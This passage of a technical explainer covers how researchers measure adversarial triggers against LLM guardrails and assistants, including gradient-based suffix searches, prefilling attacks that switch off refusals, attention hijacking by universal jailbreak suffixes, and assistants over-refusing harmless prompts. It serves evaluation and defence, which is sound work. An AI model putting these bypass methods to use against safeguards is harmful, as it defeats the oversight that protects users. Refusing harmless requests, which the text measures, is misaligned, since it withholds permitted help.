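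The same selection effect appears in guardrails. Bassani and Sanchez inserted 100 unsafe prompts into 84 jailbreak templates, which are texts designed to get around safety training and are too long to be triggers. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% of the prompts on average across the templates, but every prompt got past it in at least one template.

A useful report gives the number of times the search could run the guardrail for each prompt, and whether it had access to the guardrail's weights, its scores or only its labels. It also specifies whether the search ran on the guardrail under test or on a different model. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first a direct attack and the second a transfer attack. A low success rate for a transfer attack is weak evidence that a direct attack would fail.

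The best-known search that uses a model's weights is GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to find suffixes that make an assistant begin its answer by agreeing to a request. Against a guardrail, the search instead looks for tokens that raise the probability of the verdict "safe".

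GCG picks promising token replacements with the same gradient estimate that Wallace and colleagues used for other classifiers. It tests them by running the model, keeps an improvement, and repeats. It is called "greedy" because it keeps the best option found at each step, and "coordinate" because it changes individual token positions.

A greedy search can get stuck, so its failure to find a trigger doesn't prove that none exists. The number of possible suffixes also grows quickly with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 one-token suffixes and ten billion two-token suffixes, and no test can cover more than a small part of the ten billion.

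### Score the trigger on new prompts

Fitted and universal triggers need separate flip rates. Let h(x, t) be 1 if adding t to a caught prompt x flips the verdict, and 0 otherwise. For n prompts, the two rates are

fitted rate = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₜ h(xᵢ, t)

universal rate = maxₜ (1/n) Σᵢ h(xᵢ, t).

In the fitted rate, the maximum is inside the sum, so each prompt gets its own best string. If 100 prompts each have a single working token, different for each prompt, the fitted rate is 100% and the universal rate is 1%. With a complete search, the universal rate can never exceed the fitted rate. In practice it can, because the separate search for each prompt may reach its limit before finding a string that works.

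Researchers should also score a universal trigger on prompts they didn't use to find it. Suppose every token has a 5% chance of flipping any given prompt, at random. A search that tries 100,000 tokens on ten prompts would find, on average, about six tokens that flip at least five of them. These tokens would appear to have a flip rate of at least 50%, but they would flip only about 5% of new prompts.

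Kanwat split the data by a hash of each prompt's text, so identical prompts always fell on the same side of the split. Near-duplicates can still fall on opposite sides, so a tester should check for them separately.

Choosing the best result after the test has a similar effect. Kanwat studied additions, longer than a typical trigger, that lead a guardrail to judge the wrong text. On 300 prompts that Shieldstral had caught, one kind of addition flipped 70.9%, while the best of 52 kinds flipped 99.2%. Kanwat notes that the best kind was chosen after the test. Kanwat also reports results for a kind chosen in advance, which flipped between 71.7% and 100% on the five guardrails. These results better indicate what a single planned attempt would achieve.

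### Report the uncertainty

A flip rate from 100 prompts can easily be off by ten percentage points. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval, which also works when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. For an observed rate p, n prompts and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

In the invented example near the start, trigger A flipped 27 of 90 caught prompts, or 30%. The formula gives an interval from 22% to 40%. Testing four times as many prompts would roughly halve the interval's width. If none of 20 prompts flip, the true rate could still be as high as 16%. If none of 75 flip, as with Kanwat's filler on Shieldstral, the upper limit is 5%.

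The formula assumes the prompts are independent. If a tester tries three versions of an addition on each of 300 prompts, the 900 results can't be treated as 900 independent prompts, because a prompt that is easy to flip is likely to flip all three times. Kanwat handled this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, in this case drawing prompts first and then versions within each prompt.

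The tester can compare a trigger with filler on the same prompts using McNemar's test, which Young used to compare guardrails. The test uses only the prompts where the two results differ. Suppose trigger A alone flips 24 prompts, the filler alone flips four, and both flip three. The statistic is (24 − 4)² / (24 + 4) = 14.3, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

### One to four tokens against 15 models

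Bassani and Sanchez ran the broadest test of very short suffixes. They adapted GCG to attack 13 guardrails and two set-ups of Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model that they prompted to classify text. The table gives the share of their 100 unsafe prompts that each model labelled safe.

| Model | Nothing added | One token | Two tokens | Four tokens | Minimum flip rate, one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
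| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1% | 8% | 40% | 93% | 7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 13% | 56% | 98% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B with MD-Judge's prompt | 2% | 15% | 72% | 86% | 13% |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 0% | 15% | 40% | 81% | 15% |
| Llama Guard Permissive | 6% | 26% | 68% | 96% | 21% |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 32% | 77% | 97% | 32% |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 41% | 98% | 100% | 40% |
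| Llama Guard | 14% | 42% | 76% | 99% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3% | 44% | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 26% | 53% | 77% | 93% | 36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 54% | 95% | 100% | 54% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 61% | 87% | 97% | 46% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 78% | 92% | 100% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B | 13% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| **Average** | **7.1%** | **44.5%** | **77.7%** | **96.0%** | **41%** |

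The middle columns include prompts that the model missed even with nothing added. The last column subtracts those misses and divides by the share of prompts the model had caught. The result is a minimum because a token may also have led a model to catch a prompt it had missed before, which would mean more flips than the subtraction shows. The correction matters most for ShieldGemma 2B, where it lowers 53% to 36%.

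With 100 prompts, the 95% interval for Llama Guard 3 8B with one added token is 44% to 63%. The intervals for the two Granite Guardian 3.1 models overlap heavily, so their order is uncertain, but the gap between them and Llama Guard 2 is far too large to be due to chance.

Model size doesn't explain the differences. Four guardrail versions come in two sizes. With one added token, the larger model did worse than the smaller one in Granite Guardian 3.1, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, but better in Granite Guardian 3.

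Instructions may matter more. With one added token, Mistral 7B missed 89% of the harmful prompts under its usual instructions but only 15% under those written for MD-Judge, using the same weights. This is a single comparison, and the gap narrowed with four added tokens, when the model missed 100% under its usual instructions and 86% under MD-Judge's.

Bassani and Sanchez summarise the one-token result by writing that "a single adversarial token can deceive them 44.5% of the time", but the experiment doesn't show that the same token works on every prompt. They seem to have run a separate search for each prompt, although they never say so outright. They describe GCG as finding a suffix for "a prompt", and they count how many of the 100 prompts it got past each model. They name no shared token and report no test on prompts outside the search, so the 54 prompts that got past Llama Guard 3 8B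 could each have needed a different token.

They also don't report the search budget, so a longer search might have raised the lower rates. They didn't add the suffixes to their 100 safe prompts, though they did test those prompts in five role-play templates. Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged every unsafe prompt inside the templates, but also every safe one. The low one-token rates of the Granite Guardian 3.1 models, whose developers had trained them on GCG suffixes, could partly reflect a similar tendency to flag odd-looking text.

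Other searches have been much less successful. In *SelfGrader* (2026), a random search for suffixes that push Llama Guard towards "safe" barely improved on the attack prompts it started from. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) recorded no successful suffix attacks in 300 attempts on an assistant behind an 8-billion-parameter guardrail. That study counted harmful answers, so its result also depends on the assistant. It measures the guardrail's weakness only if the search targeted the guardrail's verdict. Neither result contradicts the high rates that Bassani and Sanchez found with gradients, because a weaker search, or one with a different target, can miss triggers that exist.

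### Why the guardrail must not have seen the prompts

If a guardrail's developers trained it on a public test set, it will probably flag the prompts in that set by a wide margin. A trigger tested on those prompts will then seem weaker than it is on real traffic.

Young compared accuracy on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard 8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, the largest drop of any model. The margin of error for the new prompts is about eight points, so chance can't explain the drop. But more than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones, and some guardrails do much better on harmless prompts. Young also reports accuracy separately for harmful and harmless prompts, so the change on harmful prompts alone can be estimated.

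| Guardrail model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The last two columns are ranges because a model could have classified all ten harmless new prompts correctly or all ten incorrectly. Qwen3Guard's drop remains almost as large. Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point drop disappears because it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups, and its higher score on the public prompts came from the harmless ones.

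Young acknowledges that training on the public prompts is only one possible cause, even for Qwen3Guard. The new prompts also differed in style, framing requests as business or research, and Young wrote them to be difficult. Some may not count as harmful under every policy. One published example is only a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering.

Bassani and Sanchez reworded a role-play template but kept its logic and the same 100 unsafe prompts. Granite Guardian 3 2B missed none of the prompts with the original wording, but missed between 55% and 98% with the new one, depending on the scene. Llama Guard 3 8B's miss rate rose from at most 15% to at least 50%. The new wording may simply be a stronger attack, but the result shows that a classifier that scores well on a known text can do much worse on a slightly different one.

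### Evidence for universal triggers in guardrails

Feng and colleagues placed stock refusals before harmful answers. These refusals are the clearest example so far because their wording was taken from patterns in the training data instead of being fitted to each answer.

Searches have also found universal triggers. *PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) showed that one fixed prefix could hide many different harmful answers from a language model acting as a guardrail. *EchoGram* (Schulz and Yeung, 2025), a report from the security company HiddenLayer, found short sequences that flipped guardrail verdicts in both directions on many prompts, but it gave no flip rates for unseen prompts. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) tested fixed suffixes on unseen inputs to Jev, a commercial model that returns decisions instead of text. The suffixes flipped its decisions on 43% of 264 documents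 in ordinary classification tasks (95% interval 37% to 49%) and, in one safety test, on 9 of 30 records of unsafe behaviour by AI agents.

These results establish that some guardrails have universal triggers, but they don't show how common such triggers are in current guardrails. Most of the *FlipJev* inputs had nothing to do with safety, and 30 records give a wide interval, from 15% to 49%. None of these studies repeats Bassani and Sanchez's one-token test using a single shared token across many guardrails and new harmful prompts.

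A fitted trigger may still be universal. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* found that a suffix fitted to a single harmful request on one assistant could also work on other requests. A tester can check for this with little extra work by adding each fitted trigger, unchanged, to all the scoring prompts.

A trigger that works on many prompts may not work on many models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, studied 13 open assistants and found that triggers transferred inconsistently between them, even though most triggers found on the more vulnerable models worked on new kinds of unsafe request. An operator therefore can't infer a guardrail's flip rate from a trigger's success on a different model, and has to test the version and settings in use.

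## Measuring how often a single word gets harmless text blocked

Testers can measure how often a word gets harmless text blocked by adding it to harmless prompts and counting the verdicts that change from "safe" to "unsafe". Many published tests report only how often a guardrail flags harmless prompts that contain suspicious words, without testing the same prompts with those words removed, so their results don't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the rest of the prompt. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) showed that attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose, using short strings that make a guardrail reject most ordinary requests.

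### The NotInject test

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduces NotInject, a test set for detectors of prompt injection, which is text written to make an assistant drop its instructions and follow an attacker's. Such text often contains words like "ignore", so a detector can learn to flag the word itself, which is another case of imbalanced training data.

To find trigger words, Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in a set of attacks and in a set of harmless prompts, and kept those that ranked much higher in the attacks. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to filter out irrelevant candidates. Three people with security expertise then scored the remaining words from 1 to 5 for how often they appear in attacks, and Li and Liu kept the 113 words that averaged above 3. They had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences using these words: 113 with one of the words, 113 with two and 113 with three. Li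 and Liu checked by hand that the sentences were harmless, so any flag counts as a false positive.

The table shows the share of NotInject sentences that each model flagged. The last two columns give each model's results on ordinary harmless prompts and on real attacks.

| Model | One word | Two words | Three words | Ordinary prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
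| Deepset | 94.7% | 92.9% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.7% | 94.7% | 93.8% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 23.9% | 52.2% | 54.0% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.7% | 7.1% | 20.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to classify | 4.4% | 14.2% | 21.2% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 8.8% | 10.6% | 18.6% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The first three detectors flagged about two thirds or more of the ordinary prompts, so the suspicious words can't be the only reason they flagged nearly all of NotInject. Llama Guard 3 had almost no false positives, but it also missed most of the attacks, which it was not designed to detect. A NotInject score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of attacks the detector catches.

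### Training on the suspicious words

InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector. They trained it on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 attacks, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A lone token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged pointed to a learned bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences, each containing one to three of the flagged tokens. Li and Liu added these sentences to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch.

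The false positive rate on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, while the share of attacks caught rose from 76% to 77%. Continuing to train the existing detector instead of starting again lowered the false positive rate only to 32%. Increasing the number of added sentences from 500 to 2,000 lowered the false positive rate from 25% to 7%, but also reduced the share of attacks caught from 81% to 71%.

The improvement may be smaller on real traffic, because the same model wrote the new training sentences and the test sentences from the same instructions. Shire and Kim (*PIDS-Bench*, 2026) found such a gap when they added harmless prompts resembling attacks to two detectors' training data. The additions nearly eliminated false positives on harmless prompts written for their benchmark, but many remained on prompts from public chat and instruction datasets.

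### Removing the words from the same prompts

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, ran five detectors on the NotInject sentences that contain three suspicious words, then again with those words deleted. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 11.5% of the sentences (about 13) with the words and 1.7% (about two) without them. For ProtectAI v2, the rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%. Deleting the words made almost no difference to Deepset's detector, which flagged 87.6% of the sentences with them and 86.7% without them.

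According to the paper's summary, inserting a single trigger token raises false refusals by up to 50%. The largest gap in its guardrail results is 49.4 percentage points, for Lakera Guard, but that gap is between sentences with three suspicious words each and a different set of ordinary prompts. Deleting the suspicious words from the same sentences lowered Lakera Guard's rate by only 10.9 points, so most of the gap must come from other differences between the two sets.

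### What one error means in 113 prompts

*Safety Reconstructed*, the paper on LLaDA-Guard, tested eight guardrails on NotInject. The table gives the number of false positives in each group of 113 sentences.

| Guardrail model | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 2 (1.77%) | 6 (5.31%) | 12 (10.62%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 (0.88%) | 4 (3.54%) |
| WildGuard | 1 (0.88%) | 1 (0.88%) | 3 (2.65%) |
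| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 (2.65%) |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 (1.77%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.88%) |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each error adds 0.88 percentage points, so two more errors are enough to triple WildGuard's rate. Qwen3Guard made no errors with one word and four with three words. If the number of words had no effect, all four errors would still fall in the same group about 12% of the time. Granite Guardian's increase from two errors to 12 is more convincing, since chance would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. LLaDA-Guard made no errors on 113 sentences, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3.3%.

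Even Granite Guardian's increase may not come entirely from the extra words, because the groups contain different sentences on different topics. According to Li and Liu, the one-word group has 58 everyday questions and 16 technical ones, while the three-word group has 19 everyday questions and 41 technical ones. A guardrail that wrongly blocks technical text more often would make more errors in the three-word group even if the extra words had no effect. A better test would compare two versions of each sentence, one with added neutral words and one with added suspicious words.

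NotInject also uses words typical of prompt injection, whereas most of these guardrails mainly detect harmful content. *Safety Reconstructed* includes a more suitable test, PHTest, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard flagged 12% of them, compared with 5% for Llama Guard 3, 7% for Llama Guard 4, 20% for the largest Qwen3Guard, 23% for WildGuard and 72% for the smallest Granite Guardian. LLaDA-Guard's perfect score on NotInject therefore doesn't mean alarming words have no effect on it.

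### Would a generative classifier be less sensitive?

LLaDA-Guard works differently from the other guardrails. It hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can fill them in when told that the text is safe, and again when told that it is unsafe. Its score is

s = ln p(text | unsafe) − ln p(text | safe),

and it flags the text if s is above zero. This makes it a generative classifier, one that models the text itself. A conventional guardrail only has to predict the label, so if one word is enough to get the label right in training, it has little reason to learn from the rest of the text.

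In a generative classifier, every word can count for or against a label. Suppose "kill" adds 2 to the score of a question about mosquitoes, and each of the other eight words subtracts 0.4. The total is 2 − 3.2 = −1.2, so the question passes.

But a naive Bayes filter is also a generative classifier, and a single word can flip its decision. If LLaDA-Guard does better, it is probably because it predicts each word from its context. The word "kill" may be about equally likely under both labels when it appears next to "mosquito", so it would hardly change the score. A naive Bayes filter gives "kill" the same weight everywhere.

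The paper doesn't test whether this design causes the low false positive rate. In the closest experiment, the researchers made LLaDA-Guard predict the label directly, using the same weights. The average F1 score on five test sets fell from 83.3 to 79.2, but those sets didn't include NotInject or PHTest. They had also trained the weights mainly to reconstruct text, which put direct prediction at a disadvantage. A fairer test would train two copies of the model on the same 40,000 examples, one with each method, and compare their false positives. Llama Guard 3 predicts labels in the usual way and made only one error on NotInject, so a guardrail doesn't need a generative design to do well on it.

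### Alarming words in questions to assistants

Safety-tuned assistants also refuse harmless questions because of single words. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open assistants on OR-Bench, a public set that includes harmless requests that sound harmful. In requests that an assistant had refused, they replaced one word with a synonym not associated with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the assistant. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points, so random variation between answers can't explain the larger drops.

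Zhang and colleagues also tested added words. They recorded an assistant's internal state just before it answered the same prompt with either an alarming word or a neutral word at the end. They then used the average difference between the two states to rank 71,583 other words for Qwen3.5-4B, a small assistant from Alibaba. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes ranked highest. The researchers added the ten top-ranked words, one at a time, to 20 harmless prompts that the assistant almost never refused. Refusals rose by 37 percentage points more than with neutral words (95% interval 28 to 47).

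These additions may not count as triggers under the definition used here. In 98.6% of the refusals, the assistant treated the added word as part of the request, and a human reader might do the same. The synonym swaps are better evidence that wording alone affects refusals, although only language models checked that the swaps preserved the meaning.

The rankings also differed between assistants. Correlations with the Qwen3.5-4B ranking ranged from 0.36 to 0.76, and only 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight assistants. A tester could start with a shared list of words, but would still need to measure their effects on each assistant.

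Ordinary wording can have a similar effect if it appears in harmful training examples. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, had GPT-4o remove the harmful parts of such examples and keep the rest. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 4% of these harmless rewrites. It refused all of them after training on harmful examples alone, and 71% after training that also included general harmless requests. The model trained on both refused 45% when GPT-4o reworded the rewrites to be less like the originals.

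Replacing about 22,000 general harmless requests with 248 examples based on the rewrites reduced refusals on OR-Bench's hardest harmless prompts from nearly 100% to 59%. But the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0% on one test set. Training against prompt injection can also make assistants overcautious. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a model trained with a defence called StruQ refused 70% to 71% of harmless texts containing words such as "ignore" or "override".

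### Why changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem

Raising a guardrail's threshold reduces false positives, but it doesn't change how far a word moves the score. Suppose, as an invented example, that a word adds 2 to the log-odds of every prompt. Of 100 harmless prompts, 40 start at −5, 30 at −3, 25 at −1 and 5 at +1. Of 100 harmful prompts, 5 start at −1, 20 at +1, 35 at +3 and 40 at +5. Thresholds of 0 and 2 on this scale correspond to probabilities of 0.5 and 0.88.

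| | Threshold 0 | Threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged without the word | 5 | 0 |
| Harmless prompts flagged with the word | 30 | 5 |
| Harmful prompts missed without the word | 5 | 25 |
| Harmful prompts missed with the word | 0 | 5 |
| Verdicts changed by the word, of 200 | 30 | 25 |

With the higher threshold, the guardrail flags 25 fewer of the harmless prompts that contain the word, but misses 20 more of the harmful prompts that don't contain it. The word still changes 25 verdicts, and in 20 of those cases the guardrail now catches a harmful prompt only because it contains the word.

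Shire and Kim measured the same trade-off on harmless prompts about security and related topics. At a threshold of 0.002, ProtectAI v2 caught 91.3% of attacks and flagged 32.2% of the harmless prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 85.8% and flagged 21.6%.

Changing the threshold helps even less when a guardrail's mistakes have extreme scores. In one training run of Shire and Kim's best detector, 62.8% of the harmless prompts scored 0.1 or lower and 32.1% scored 0.9 or higher. Moving the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 could change the verdict on only the remaining 5.1%.

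Shire and Kim also tried thresholds from 0 to 1 on three kinds of detector, training each five times. No threshold gave any of them an F1 score of at least 95 while flagging at most 10% of the harmless prompts from public datasets. Among thresholds that met the F1 requirement, the best detector's lowest false positive rate averaged 22.6%.

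## Testing whether a phrase switches off refusal in an assistant

A safety-tuned assistant writes its answers, including refusals, one token at a time. In the open models that researchers have examined most closely, the first few tokens largely determine whether the rest of the answer will be harmful, so a trigger that changes those tokens can switch off refusal.

Optimised strings of about 20 tokens switch off refusal in several small open assistants, and one team has traced the effect to a particular place in the prompt. There is much less evidence about the most capable current assistants, because published tests of them mostly use longer, rewritten prompts or whole conversations.

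### Why the first few tokens matter

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call safety training "shallow" if it mainly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens. In their tests on HEx-PHI, a public set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a version of Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

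They then took versions of these models without safety training, wrote the first words of a refusal for them, and let them continue. Writing the start of a model's answer is called prefilling. Prefilling a refusal cut Llama 2 7B's rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording, and Gemma 7B's from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A model can therefore seem safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

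Prefilling can also lead a model to give harmful answers. When Qi and colleagues started the safety-tuned Llama 2's answers with five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. This rose to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

If harmful answers nearly always begin with a compliant opening, their probability is roughly

P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation | compliant opening).

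Suppose these are 2% and 90%, so 1.8% of answers are harmful. A trigger that raises the first number to 60% raises the share of harmful answers to 54%. If training had also lowered the second number to 5%, the same trigger would raise that share to only 3%.

Ordinary safety training does little to lower the second number. As Qi and colleagues point out, people who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, which rarely begin harmfully once the model has learned to open with a refusal, so there are few harmful openings to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the shallowness to token-by-token generation, which favours text consistent with what the model has already written. If that is right, the weakness extends beyond the opening.

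### Training past the opening

To deepen the training, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on another 256 harmful instructions. In half the training samples, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. The table shows how often each kind of attack produced a harmful answer before and after this training. AdvBench is another public set of harmful instructions.

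| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

On a test of ordinary helpfulness, the training lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. It nearly stopped prefilling attacks from working but only halved the success of suffixes on HEx-PHI, which suggests that suffixes do more than change how an answer begins.

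The order of training examples can also matter. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in a staged order suppressed harmful text at positions 20 to 100 of the answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard training, averaged over three models. It also made the models more resistant to prefilling.

Later training can quickly undo shallow safety training. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful instructions with harmful answers. After six updates to the weights, its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the first tokens had changed most. In another run, they penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later ones. After the full training, the rate was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. The penalty also weakened a planted trigger, reducing the rate of harmful answers when the trigger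 was present from 90.9% to 10.9%.

Assistants that reason before answering may work differently. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer. Safety training affected that model's whole assessment, most strongly near the decision. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that OpenAI's reasoning models can also write a long chain of thought before they respond. Such a model may therefore decide whether to refuse or comply well before the first visible words of its answer.

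### Counting refusals

An assistant's answers vary between runs, so a tester should collect several answers to each instruction with the phrase and several with filler, then compare the refusal rates. Always taking the most probable next token makes the results repeatable but hides failures that occur only in some samples.

An answer's opening words are not a reliable basis for scoring it, because an assistant can begin by agreeing and then refuse. Judge models also disagree with each other. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, had five judge models recheck answers that an automated scorer had flagged as harmful during attacks on three of Anthropic's assistants. At least four of the five agreed on between 16% and 94% of the flagged answers, depending on the assistant and the attack. A tester who relies on a single judge should check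 a sample of its decisions by hand, especially when comparing assistants.

### 1,200 suffixes and 741 instructions

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) measured how often a suffix fitted to one instruction also works on others. They used GCG, the gradient-based search, to find 20-token suffixes that each made Gemma 2 2B, a small Google assistant, likely to begin its answer to one harmful instruction by agreeing.

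They then combined 1,200 of these suffixes with 741 harmful instructions, making nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it was to someone trying to cause harm, and they counted scores of at least 0.65 as successes. A suffix's universality is the share of the 741 instructions on which it succeeded.

Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions (at least 15), and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

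Only 300 of the 1,200 suffixes were the final results of searches. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the rest from intermediate steps of the same searches, so many are probably similar to each other. Universality differs slightly from the flip rate because it counts every successful instruction, including any that the assistant would have answered without a suffix.

The suffixes also made prefilling more effective. When Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote an agreeing start to the answer, adding one of the optimised suffixes usually led to more harmful answers than adding a meaningless string. The search had only aimed for an agreeing start, so the suffixes also had some other effect.

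### Blocking and restoring the effect

To find out what that was, Ben-Tov and colleagues looked at how information moves through the model. Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the assistant's answer to mark where one turn ends and the next begins. These template tokens come directly after the suffix and are the last tokens the model processes before it answers.

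The model keeps an internal state, a long list of numbers, for each token and updates it in every layer. Information can pass from one token's state to another's only through attention, which computes a weighted sum of contributions from earlier tokens. Blocking attention between two groups of tokens therefore stops information from passing directly between them.

In the knockout test, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time, in every layer. Nearly all the attacks failed when they blocked the path to the template tokens, while blocking the other paths only occasionally made an attack fail.

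The suffix influences the answer through the template tokens even when the opening is fixed. When the assistant's answer was prefilled with an agreement, blocking the path from the suffix to the template tokens still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. The blocking therefore does more than stop the assistant from beginning with an agreement.

Ben-Tov and colleagues used patching to test whether restoring the template tokens' information was enough to make a failed attack succeed. They matched 300 failed attacks with successful ones that used the same instruction, then copied what the template tokens had received through attention in the successful run into the failed run. This alone made most of the failed attacks succeed, and including the first few answer tokens made slightly more succeed.

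Knockout removes only what the suffix sends, so it shows that this contribution is necessary. But patching replaces everything the template tokens receive, including information from the instruction, so it doesn't show that the suffix's contribution is enough by itself.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also points to the template tokens. It reports that the tokens that open the assistant's turn reveal the model's own assessment of harm much more clearly than the text of its answer does, even when the researchers inserted those tokens partway through an answer.

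### The dominance score

Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much of what the last template token receives comes from the suffix. In a given layer, let v_i be the contribution that attention carries from token i to the last template token, added up over all the layer's attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own weights. Let Y be the sum of the contributions from all tokens. The dominance score of a group of tokens T is

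D(T) = ( (Σ v_i for i in T) · Y ) / ( Y · Y ).

The score measures how far a group's contribution points in the same direction as the total, and the scores of all groups in a prompt add up to 1.

Real contributions contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the instruction (0, 1) and the remaining tokens (1, 0). The total Y is (4, 2), so Y · Y is 20. The suffix scores (3 × 4 + 1 × 2) / 20 = 0.7, the instruction scores 0.1, and the rest score 0.2. A group's score is negative if its contribution points against the total, and another group's score can then exceed 1.

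Ben-Tov and colleagues call it "hijacking" when one group scores much higher than the others. They compared optimised suffixes with random words, irrelevant facts, requests about style, and handwritten demands to comply, using 30 harmful instructions. In the upper half of the layers, the optimised suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as any other kind. All the suffixes were about 20 tokens long and came at the end of the prompt, so the difference isn't due to length or position.

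The instruction's score was very low in the successful attacks. This may be why meaningless text can outweigh an obviously harmful request: little information about the request reaches the last template token before the assistant starts its answer. The assistant can still write a relevant answer because the tokens it generates afterwards can attend to the instruction directly.

### Does stronger hijacking make a suffix more universal?

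For 350 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged each suffix's dominance score over a set of instructions and compared the average with the suffix's universality. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the suffixes in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was 0.55 in layer 20 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.62). For 100 suffixes on Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small assistant from Alibaba, it was 0.62 in layer 21 (0.46 to 0.74).

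The correlation of 0.55 is moderate. Differences in hijacking account for about 30% of the variation in the universality ranks (0.55² ≈ 0.30). The most universal suffixes all had high dominance scores, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a suffix works widely. The intervals are probably also too narrow, since 350 suffixes from 300 searches can't all be independent.

Three checks strengthen the evidence that hijacking is related to universality. Ben-Tov and colleagues used ten instructions to find the layers with the strongest correlation and got similar correlations on the other 20. The pattern also held when they measured dominance only in prompts that the assistant had refused, so it isn't just a side effect of successful attacks. When they changed the search to favour hijacking, it found suffixes that were more universal on average in all three assistants they tested, which suggests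 that the relationship is at least partly causal.

A tester with access to the weights could use the score to shortlist phrases with little compute, because it requires only one pass through the model and no generated answer. The tester would still have to run the shortlisted phrases and read the answers.

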